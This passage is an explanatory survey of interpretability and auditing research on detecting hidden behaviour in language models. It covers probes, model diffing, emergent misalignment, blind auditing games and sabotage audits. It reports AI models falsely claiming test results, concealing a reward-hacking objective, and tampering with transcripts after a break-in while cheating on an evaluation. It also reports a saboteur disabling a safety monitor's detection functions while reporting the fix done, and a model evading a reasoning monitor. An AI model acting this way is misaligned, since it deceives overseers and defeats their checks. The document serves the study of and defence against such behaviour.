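Sampling 50 tokens works well for ideas that persist through a transcript, but badly for brief ones. If the model represents a grader on 2% of tokens, the sample misses it 36% of the time. If the model represents the idea of concealment on one token in a thousand, the sample misses it 95% of the time. The earlier method of taking the maximum over all tokens works much better for such brief ideas, if a feature or probe for them exists.

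In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described a search that starts from behaviour. The investigator examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Claude clustered the findings, and people reviewed the clusters. The reviewers also had ratings, on a five-point scale, of how much each finding revealed about the model's motives.

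| System card | What selected the transcripts | Transcripts covered | How internals were interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | SAE features | Periodic samples from post-training | Feature labels |
| June 2026 | Trained probes, plus other sources | Every transcript during most of post-training | Written descriptions of activations |
| September 2026 | Behavioural monitoring | Flagged transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot | Written descriptions of activations |

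One of the September finds was a coding session in which the model could not run code. It wrote two strategies for a game's computer opponent and reported that the second had clearly won in its test runs. The transcript alone is enough to prove this was false. The descriptions add evidence that the model represented the result as invented, which would make the report a lie rather than a mistake. Other patterns included leaving out a caveat that the model represented as important, and treating an action as approved when the user had never approved it. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

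Starting from behaviour gives the investigator better material, but it loses the main advantage of searching internals, which is finding problems that a behavioural monitor can miss. The emptied files looked like a valid solution, so such a monitor might never have flagged them. It may also miss deliberate concealment. When Anthropic instructed Claude Mythos 5.1 to complete harmful side tasks without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning, the model succeeded in 16–17% of attempts.

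Anthropic continued to examine the internals of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a section-by-section review, that the November system card has a white-box section.

### Detectors trained on labelled examples

If researchers can collect examples of a behaviour, they can train a detector for it without building a dictionary at all. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies this to models that cheat on their tasks. The researchers started with simple artificial examples of code and used the difference between two averages:

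d = (average activation with reward hacking) − (average activation without it)

The result, d, is a direction in the activations, and a new activation scores highly if it points the same way. This method uses the same contrast as Anthropic's pairs, but it doesn't require an SAE to have learned the concept.

To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for internet texts that strongly activated it. One described computer makers designing processors to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Another described a neural network that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the images. These texts are unlike the artificial code examples, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general. But like the features for deception, the direction can be active when a model is only reading about such behavior.

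According to Goodfire, its trained probes catch cases of reward hacking that a language model reading the written reasoning misses, and they work well on data unlike their training examples. The probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model already computes, while having a second language model read everything would be slow and expensive. Developers could use the probes to stop an attempt at reward hacking in progress, or to find broken and impossible tasks like the one with the missing deletion tool.

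Probes may also be harder to evade than a monitor that reads transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire reports that the models tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. Editing a transcript doesn't change the activations a probe has already read.

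Reward hacking is an unusually easy target because it is so common that researchers can collect thousands of real cases on which to test a detector. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of attempts across three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks. Much of this was far milder than a break-in. For example, models reasoned about hidden tests or copied a remembered solution.

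A detector with the same error rates would be much less useful for finding a rare behaviour. If half of all attempts contain the behaviour, a detector that catches 90% of cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean attempts is correct in about 99% of its alarms. When only one attempt in 100,000 contains it, false alarms far outnumber the real cases, as they would with Feng and colleagues' monitor.

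Artificial examples could partly make up for the lack of real ones. Researchers could write pairs of texts about a kind of concealment that no model has yet shown and train a probe on the difference between them. This would extend the search to dangers that people can describe but have not yet observed. Testing the probe would be harder, because if it has never correctly flagged a transcript, it may be detecting the wrong thing, or the transcripts may not have contained any concealment.

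## Does comparing a model with an earlier version narrow the search?

Probes and labelled features only help if someone can describe the danger in advance. If researchers still have an earlier version of the model, they can instead compare the two versions and look for whatever changed, a method called model diffing. Many unwanted behaviours enter a model during finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

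A feature that is very rare in ordinary text can still change a lot between the two versions. Such a feature can rank near the top because subtracting one average from the other removes whatever the two sides share, as with Anthropic's pairs of similar texts.

### Ranking features by change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe a simple version of the method:

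1. Run both versions of the model on the same prompts and record the average value of every SAE feature in each.
2. Subtract the earlier average from the later one and sort the features by how much they rose.
3. Steer with the features at the top. A relevant feature should produce the unwanted behaviour when added to the earlier version, and reduce it when subtracted from the later one.
4. Read the texts on which the remaining features are most active, and label them.

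The OpenAI researchers wanted to explain emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered earlier that year. A model finetuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with security holes, can become malicious on unrelated subjects. After the researchers finetuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it answered a user's request for ten quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

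Their SAE had 2.1 million features. They compared the original GPT-4o with nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They kept the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most on average. They then steered the original model with each one and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

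The comparison cut the candidate pool by a factor of 2,100, and ten of the remaining 1,000 candidates (1%) made the final list. Steering did much of the narrowing, because the size of the change only roughly predicted a feature's effect. The most effective feature ranked 10th by change, and the others ranked between 31st and 573rd. An analyst who stopped after the first 100 would have seen only four of the ten. Recall is unknown, because the researchers tested only the 1,000 candidates by steering.

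The most effective feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm or fiction. One responds to satirical bad advice and another to understatement, so someone searching the labels for "deception" or "harm" would probably have missed them.

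Different features also produced different kinds of harm. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

Comparing the models sometimes revealed a problem before ordinary tests did. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

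The 44 prompts made the search easier, because Betley and colleagues had chosen them to bring out behaviour they already knew about. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only the finetuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so an analyst reading through those features could have found them. But steering is only useful as a filter if researchers can measure the behaviour, which they can't do if nobody has noticed it. Wang and colleagues also point out that theirs was an easy case. The misbehaviour was common and the finetuning was short and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to be among those that changed most.

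### Choosing the right comparison

A partial replication in 2025 found similar features in two much smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after finetuning them on bad medical advice. Its SAEs had 131,072 features each. Instead of subtracting feature values, the researchers subtracted the average activations and checked which features pointed the same way as the difference:

δ = (average activation after finetuning) − (average activation before)

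sⱼ = (δ · dⱼ) / (‖δ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j. The score sⱼ is 1 if the change points exactly along the feature and 0 if the two are perpendicular. They recorded the activations at the last token before the model's answer, where they expected to find a lot of information about that answer.

The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features in one layer of each model, using Claude's labels and a quick steering test, and picked out ten. In Llama, these included a feature for an evil persona, active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and one for psychological manipulation. In Qwen, they included features for cruelty and fictional villains. Ablating the ten features considerably reduced the share of misaligned answers, although some misalignment remained. The lists of features stayed fairly stable when the researchers repeated the finetuning with different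 random starting points.

In the replication, many of the same features also rose in a model finetuned on *good* medical advice, though by less. This is a weakness in the ranking, because a rise in a villain feature is not enough to show that the new training was harmful. One tentative explanation is that chat training strongly suppresses such features and any further training slightly weakens that suppression.

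*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with one finetuned on harmless data about the same subject, so that features reflecting only the subject rank lower. Suppose one model is finetuned on bad medical advice and another on good medical advice. A medicine feature rises from 0.5 to 2.0 in both, while a villain feature rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with bad advice and to 0.4 with good. Comparing the bad-advice model with the original ranks the medicine feature first, because it rose by 1.5 and the villain feature by 0.8. Comparing it with the good-advice model ranks the villain feature first, with a difference of 0.5 against 0 for medicine. The method lists the 200 features with the largest rises for each subject and gives priority to those on several lists. It requires an extra round of finetuning and knowing which data are harmless.

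The choice of SAE matters too. In the replication, SAEs trained on pretraining text seemed to turn up far fewer relevant features than those trained on chats. OpenAI's SAE worked well despite being trained on pretraining text, perhaps because it had 16 times as many features.

### One dictionary for two models

An SAE trained on the earlier version may have no feature for a concept the model learned later. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by finetuning the SAE's dictionary as well and examining how its features changed. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary from both models.

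Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders for a base model, which only predicts text, and the chat model made from it. The encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one value fⱼ for each feature. Each model then has its own decoder:

x̂_base = Σ fⱼ aⱼ + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ fⱼ cⱼ + b_chat

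Here aⱼ is the direction of feature j in the base model and cⱼ is its direction in the chat model. If only the chat model uses a feature, aⱼ should shrink to zero. The usual ranking therefore compares the lengths of the two directions:

rⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖aⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖aⱼ‖)]

A feature with equal lengths scores 0.5, and one that exists only in the chat model scores 1. An analyst looking for something new would start with the features that score above 0.9.

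Minder and colleagues showed that many of these features are not new. The original crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which is proportional to fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖), can hide a concept's presence in the base model.

Shrinkage can make a feature appear new to the chat model when the base model also has it. Suppose a concept contributes a direction of length 1 to the chat model and 0.1 to the base model, the feature's activation fⱼ is 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. Keeping the base direction adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the training loss. Dropping it adds only 0.1² = 0.01 in squared error, so training drops it.

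The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns two separate features for one shared concept, one for each model. A shared feature with length 1 in both models has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1. Two single-model features of length 1 have the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't push training toward the shared feature.

To detect shrinkage and decoupling, the researchers scaled each supposedly new feature to best fit the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model's, and divided the first scaling factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features looked specific to the chat model, but most were affected by shrinkage or decoupling. Inspecting them all at a minute each would take about 53 hours, most of it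 on concepts the base model already had.

A variant called BatchTopK largely fixes this. It replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of texts, so two features for one concept take two places instead of one. The features it identified as specific to the chat model were easier to interpret and included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

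Even these features may not represent new concepts. Both models share the value fⱼ, so if finetuning makes a model use an old concept in new situations, the crosscoder may need a separate feature for the new use. This helps a safety search, because the analyst may be looking for an old concept used in a new situation.

### Comparing neurons

Comparing neurons is simpler because a finetuned model normally has the same neurons as its earlier version, so researchers don't have to train a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap compared matching neurons in test models with backdoors, emergent misalignment or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. They concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. This fits OpenAI's finding that misaligned training makes existing persona features more active.

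The researchers also tested whether neurons help an auditing agent. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, they used 68 sets of small finetuning changes, most of them publicly available. Ten were clean and 58 contained hidden behaviours such as false facts, exploiting flaws in scoring or assuming the user's gender. Some models hinted at a secret word but never said it, and denied it when the user guessed correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without knowing how the model had been trained.

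| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the largest finetuning change | 61% |
| Both of these, plus information about neurons | 75% |

Steering along the overall change produced 21 of the 35 percentage points gained, before the auditor had any information about individual neurons. That information mainly helped in cases where steering was not enough. The percentages cover only models with a hidden behavior, so they don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

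In one case, the model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron information identified it in all three attempts. This result seems to contradict the rule that a search can't find a backdoor without its trigger.

The likely explanation is that narrow finetuning leaves obvious traces of its purpose in a model's activations, probably because the model overfits to the small data set. Mixing pretraining text into the finetuning data removes most of these traces. A backdoor that entered a model among millions of ordinary training examples would probably be harder to find than one planted for an experiment, so the 75% may be too optimistic for commercial models.

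### When the danger is not in the difference

Comparison fails if the earlier version already has the problem to the same degree. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the directions for misaligned personas before any harmful finetuning. The comparison with GPT-4o could detect such a persona because finetuning made it more active. If a jailbreak can bring out the persona equally well in both versions, the difference is zero and the feature lands in the middle of the ranking.

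Comparing a model with an earlier version is particularly difficult when looking for knowledge it learned in pretraining, such as how to make a weapon. The only version before pretraining is a network with random weights, which has no concepts to compare.

Dangerous knowledge can show up as a change between versions if developers later try to remove it. Shone and Dunlap studied 23 models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to delete such knowledge, in this case about hacking. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that some of these models did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to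 their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

Outside researchers often lack an earlier version to compare. They can create a substitute by training a clean public model to imitate the suspect one, as in activation-matched finetuning, but some differences will then be due to imperfect imitation. Developers have their earlier versions, but post-training changes a model far more than finetuning on a few thousand examples of bad advice does. They would have to find a dangerous change among all the changes that made the model a useful assistant. Comparing snapshots taken close together during training would leave fewer changes to sort through each time, but would require many more comparisons.

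The prompts also have to reveal the difference between the models. If finetuning raises a feature's value by 5, but only on one prompt in 100,000, its average rises by 0.00005, and a harmless feature that rises by 0.01 on every prompt will rank far above it. Taking the maximum instead of the average, as Anthropic did with transcripts, would not help if none of the prompts activated the feature.

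## Do auditors who look inside a model find hidden behaviour in blind tests?

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether there was anything to find. If researchers plant a hidden behaviour in the model, they can count how often auditors correctly identify it. They can also give the same model to auditors with different tools to see which tools help.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

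*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a blind auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited flaws in reward models. A reward model is a network that imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train an assistant. If a reward model rates some bad answers highly, the assistant can learn to give them.

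The organisers wrote documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate didn't belong, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The organisers trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new ones it read about in a prompt. This suggests it had learned the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The organisers then trained it to conceal this objective.

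Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of the flaws and list more than 90% of those flaws. The table shows the hours before a team discovered that the model knew about the flaws, after which the full list was easy to get.

| Team | Access | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours | Result |
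|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 | Success |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 | Success |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Success |
| 4 | Outputs only | Over 14 | Over 70 | Failure |

One researcher on Team 1 checked which SAE features activated on prompts about "potentially concerning" behaviour, a phrase from the game's instructions. The second prompt activated a feature for flaws in reward models, and the texts that activated it included the planted documents.

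Team 2 started from odd behaviour in conversations. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then inspected features with similar directions. One of these led the team to training examples that contained a tag for private notes. The organisers had failed to remove this tag from 44 of about 70,000 examples. The team made the model begin its answers with the tag, which exposed more odd behaviour. When the team put everything it had noticed into one prompt, the feature for flaws in reward models was the eighth most active.

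Team 3 also controlled how the model's answers began, using openings such as a private note about what not to mention. Among hundreds of samples, it noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. Before it could search the data for those terms, it happened to find a planted document while searching for a made-up person's name.

Team 1's time of 90 minutes makes feature search look faster than it usually would be, because it is the time of the fastest person in a larger group. Anthropic had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member solved the game before most of the others were awake, so the organisers split the team in two. Team 3 needed less time than Team 2 and never looked inside the model.

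### How much depended on the training data

All three successful teams found the answer in the planted documents, which were about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the pretraining sample, or one in 10,000. In practice, Team 3 used only the model's outputs and the data, so the data was its main advantage over Team 4. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary search by meaning, which found the same documents for some of the prompts that had worked with SAEs. SAEs did better on other prompts.

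Anthropic then replaced the human teams with an auditing agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent solved the game in 13% of attempts and often stuck to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Much of the gain may come from the extra attempts, since four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time.

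Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the planted documents. The failure is an extreme case of the frequency threshold.

An open replication found slightly stronger evidence for SAEs. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. Two prompting tricks that had sometimes exposed the original model failed almost completely. But a publicly available SAE, trained without the planted documents, had a feature that was active when the model exploited several different flaws. In the unmodified Llama model, this feature mostly responds to chemistry and technology, so its label would have given an auditor little reason for suspicion. The researchers didn't run a blind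 game, so nobody knows whether the feature would have helped.

### Fifty-six models and one automated auditor

Results on one objective may not generalise to others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the one that explicitly penalised confessions worked better. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, planting method and method of training against confession.

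The auditing agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Has the target continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
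| User sampling with a helper | Has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Fixes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The helper is a second model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without it, text completion, user sampling and prefilling did no better than chat alone.

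Five of the tools read or changed activations: two kinds of steering, SAE features, the logit lens (which turns activations from a middle layer into predicted words) and activation oracles (which answer questions about an activation in ordinary language). These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training. On models given the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. Because the four groups are the same size, the tools' average effect across all the models was close to zero.

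SAE features helped in some individual cases. One model trained on documents expressed scepticism about specific AI laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI regulation. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with prefilling with a helper.

### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the agent's success rate, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents neglect tools. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When the agent could set the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would have said anyway.

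Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries. Many of Petri's test conversations gave the target opportunities for sabotage, but most of the planted behaviours had little to do with sabotage.

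Finally, evidence doesn't always lead an auditor to the right explanation. For a model that faked coding solutions, the SAE tool listed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model wrote its answers to fit the tests.

The SAE tool's design may also have contributed. It always returned features active on the same 50 generic prompts, while the researcher in Team 1 could write new prompts and see how the features changed. A feature active only on one unusual subject would probably never appear in the tool's results. AuditBench therefore provides little evidence about how well an agent would do if it could search the whole dictionary.

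### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder gives the auditor sentences instead of a list of features. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the system consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The first reads one activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, giving ĥ(z). Training minimises the average squared error:

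L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The researchers report the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, then FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The model that writes descriptions learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. To get readable text, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

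Since there is no fixed dictionary, a description can name a concept that has no SAE feature. But a faint concept adds little to the reconstruction, so the description may leave it out. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of this in a small model, Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less informative about the model's unwritten mathematical reasoning, although reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have replaced details useful for auditing.

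Descriptions also contain invented details. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more reliable when they are about broad themes rather than specifics, and when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy during a short final phase of training. When they rewarded it throughout, the descriptions became vague.

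Planting known secrets in models helps measure false alarms. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. When all the models were given the same text, the autoencoders' descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12–25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

### The auditing game without the training data

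Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave a natural language autoencoder to agents playing the 2025 auditing game. The researchers trained the autoencoder and an SAE on generic text only. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the autoencoder but without access to the target's training data found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

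In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations, some of which mentioned known biases of reward models. The autoencoder's training text contained nothing about the fictional study, but its two models started as copies of the target model, so their weights already contained the information.

Agents with access to all the training data also did better with an autoencoder, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't help. When agents had only the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder didn't improve results. Agents did worse with the full data than with the pretraining data alone, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage.

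At a success rate of 12–15%, about one attempt in seven or eight succeeds, so someone working on a real model would have to pick out the one correct report from six or seven wrong ones. The researchers also knew to look at a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for flaws in reward models. The output of autoencoders for a later layer referred to individual flaws but not to reward models.

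### Why the two tests differ

Tools that work from outside the model do better in AuditBench, while the autoencoder, which reads activations, does better in the auditing game without training data. The main reason is probably that the tasks differ. An AuditBench agent has to name a behaviour, and enough varied prompts can make many behaviours visible. In the game, an agent has to find the common cause of dozens of behaviours, and the model has learned to conceal that cause. Even in the game, the autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them connect those behaviours to reward models.

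Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found the opposite pattern with a different method, a small add-on trained to make finetuned models describe their own learned behaviours. With the add-on, the open replication of the game's model revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never stated that it was trying to please reward models. On AuditBench, agents succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool in that comparison, although text completion with a helper reaches 58.0% in AuditBench's revised results.

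The autoencoder experiment also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor instead of the smaller Haiku 4.5, and the agent could get descriptions of activations from conversations it had started itself. AuditBench didn't test natural language autoencoders, so its results don't show that they would fail there.

In other tests, on models with emergent misalignment, tools that read activations clearly outperformed an auditor limited to outputs (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The best method on average was also the simplest, a direct comparison of activations before and after finetuning. It needs no training, but it does require the model from before finetuning.

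A more capable auditor may be able to find some of what activation descriptions reveal without looking inside the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language and a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. A fair test of internal tools should therefore include a strong model that reads the same transcripts without them.

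### Three saboteurs and two benign models

An audit can also fail by flagging a harmless model as dangerous. In the game and in AuditBench, every target had a hidden behaviour, so neither test measured how often this happens. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and reported that the service was fixed.

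This audit examined behaviour rather than activations. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 test scenarios, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The benign models still caused some false alarms. One gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor, and an auditor would have had to investigate it before a real release. Two benign models are too few to estimate how often audits accuse harmless ones. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

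The automated agent's report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always assessed individual transcripts correctly, but the evidence of sabotage was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Treutlein and colleagues deliberately chose an easy case. They didn't train the three sabotaging models to hide from audits, and all three sometimes sabotaged tasks openly. A model that only made its work slightly worse would be much harder to catch, because each failure could look like an ordinary error.

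### How realistic are planted behaviours?

AuditBench shows that agents' success depends heavily on how a behaviour was planted. For the same 14 behaviours, averaged over tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. If the training method alone can more than halve the success rate, results on planted behaviours are a poor guide to how well auditors would find behaviours that nobody planted.

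Some aspects of these tests make them easier for the auditor than a real audit. Narrow finetuning leaves readable traces in activations, and the documents in the auditing game stated the secret explicitly, whereas an unplanned behaviour might emerge from many training examples that each look harmless. Other aspects make the tests harder, such as explicitly training the model to deny the behaviour, which may never have been done to an ordinary model.

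Natural language autoencoders have also helped to explain unplanned behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it answered. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The behaviour was already visible in the model's answers, so the autoencoder helped only to find its cause.

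Planted behaviours are also much more common than the rarest real ones. An auditor can provoke the chocolate habit by asking for recipes. Earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules and hid it so rarely that a sample of 2,100 ordinary transcripts would have at most about a 2% chance of containing an example. Test scenarios can raise that chance only if they happen to recreate the right circumstances.

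Sheshadri and colleagues also searched 11,060 AuditBench transcripts for behaviours they had not planned. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the training data and retrained the affected models. Other oddities appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new samples, and the researchers concluded they might be artefacts of random sampling. A dangerous behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses would probably not appear in 17,000 samples, so researchers using the same check could dismiss it as noise.

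## How can a find be shown to cause the behaviour?

A suspicious feature may cause a behaviour, or it may just be active when the behaviour occurs. To find out which, researchers change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Why labels and examples show only correlation

A feature's label describes when the feature is active, not what it does. Suppose a feature is active whenever a model deletes files without permission. It might help cause the deletion, represent the risk of deleting, or just respond to the word "delete". The examples that activate it most strongly could look the same in all three cases.

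*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a feature whose most strongly activating texts would have misled an analyst about its effect. GPT-5 summarised those texts as long political arguments about policy and ideology. But when the researchers added the feature to a model's activations, the answers became aggressive and inflammatory. Of all the features they tested, it pushed models most strongly towards misalignment.

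A label can also be wrong about when the feature is active, which takes less work to check. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) has a language model propose an explanation and then look for counterexamples. The model writes unrelated text that might activate the feature, and paraphrases strong examples to try to make the feature inactive. If a paraphrase with the same meaning doesn't activate the feature, the feature probably responds to wording. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions on texts where the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. This test is harder than telling the feature's examples from random text. For instance, a description of a biological weapons feature should also rule out harmless virology.

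An accurate description of a feature does not show that the feature causes the behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that a feature may predict sentiment, work for steering sentiment, or carry the model's own judgement of sentiment, and that these claims need different tests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an extreme example from a toy model whose true features are known. A learned direction can match a true feature perfectly while the encoder never activates it when that feature is present, so ablating it would change nothing.

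### Steering, ablation and attribution

Researchers use two interventions and one quick estimate:

Steering: h → h + αd

Ablation: h → h − fᵢdᵢ

Attribution: aᵢ = fᵢ (g · dᵢ)

Here h is an activation, d is the direction to add and α is the strength. The value of feature i is fᵢ and its direction is dᵢ. The gradient g measures how quickly some output score changes as each number in h increases. The score might be the model's preference for deleting a file over asking first.

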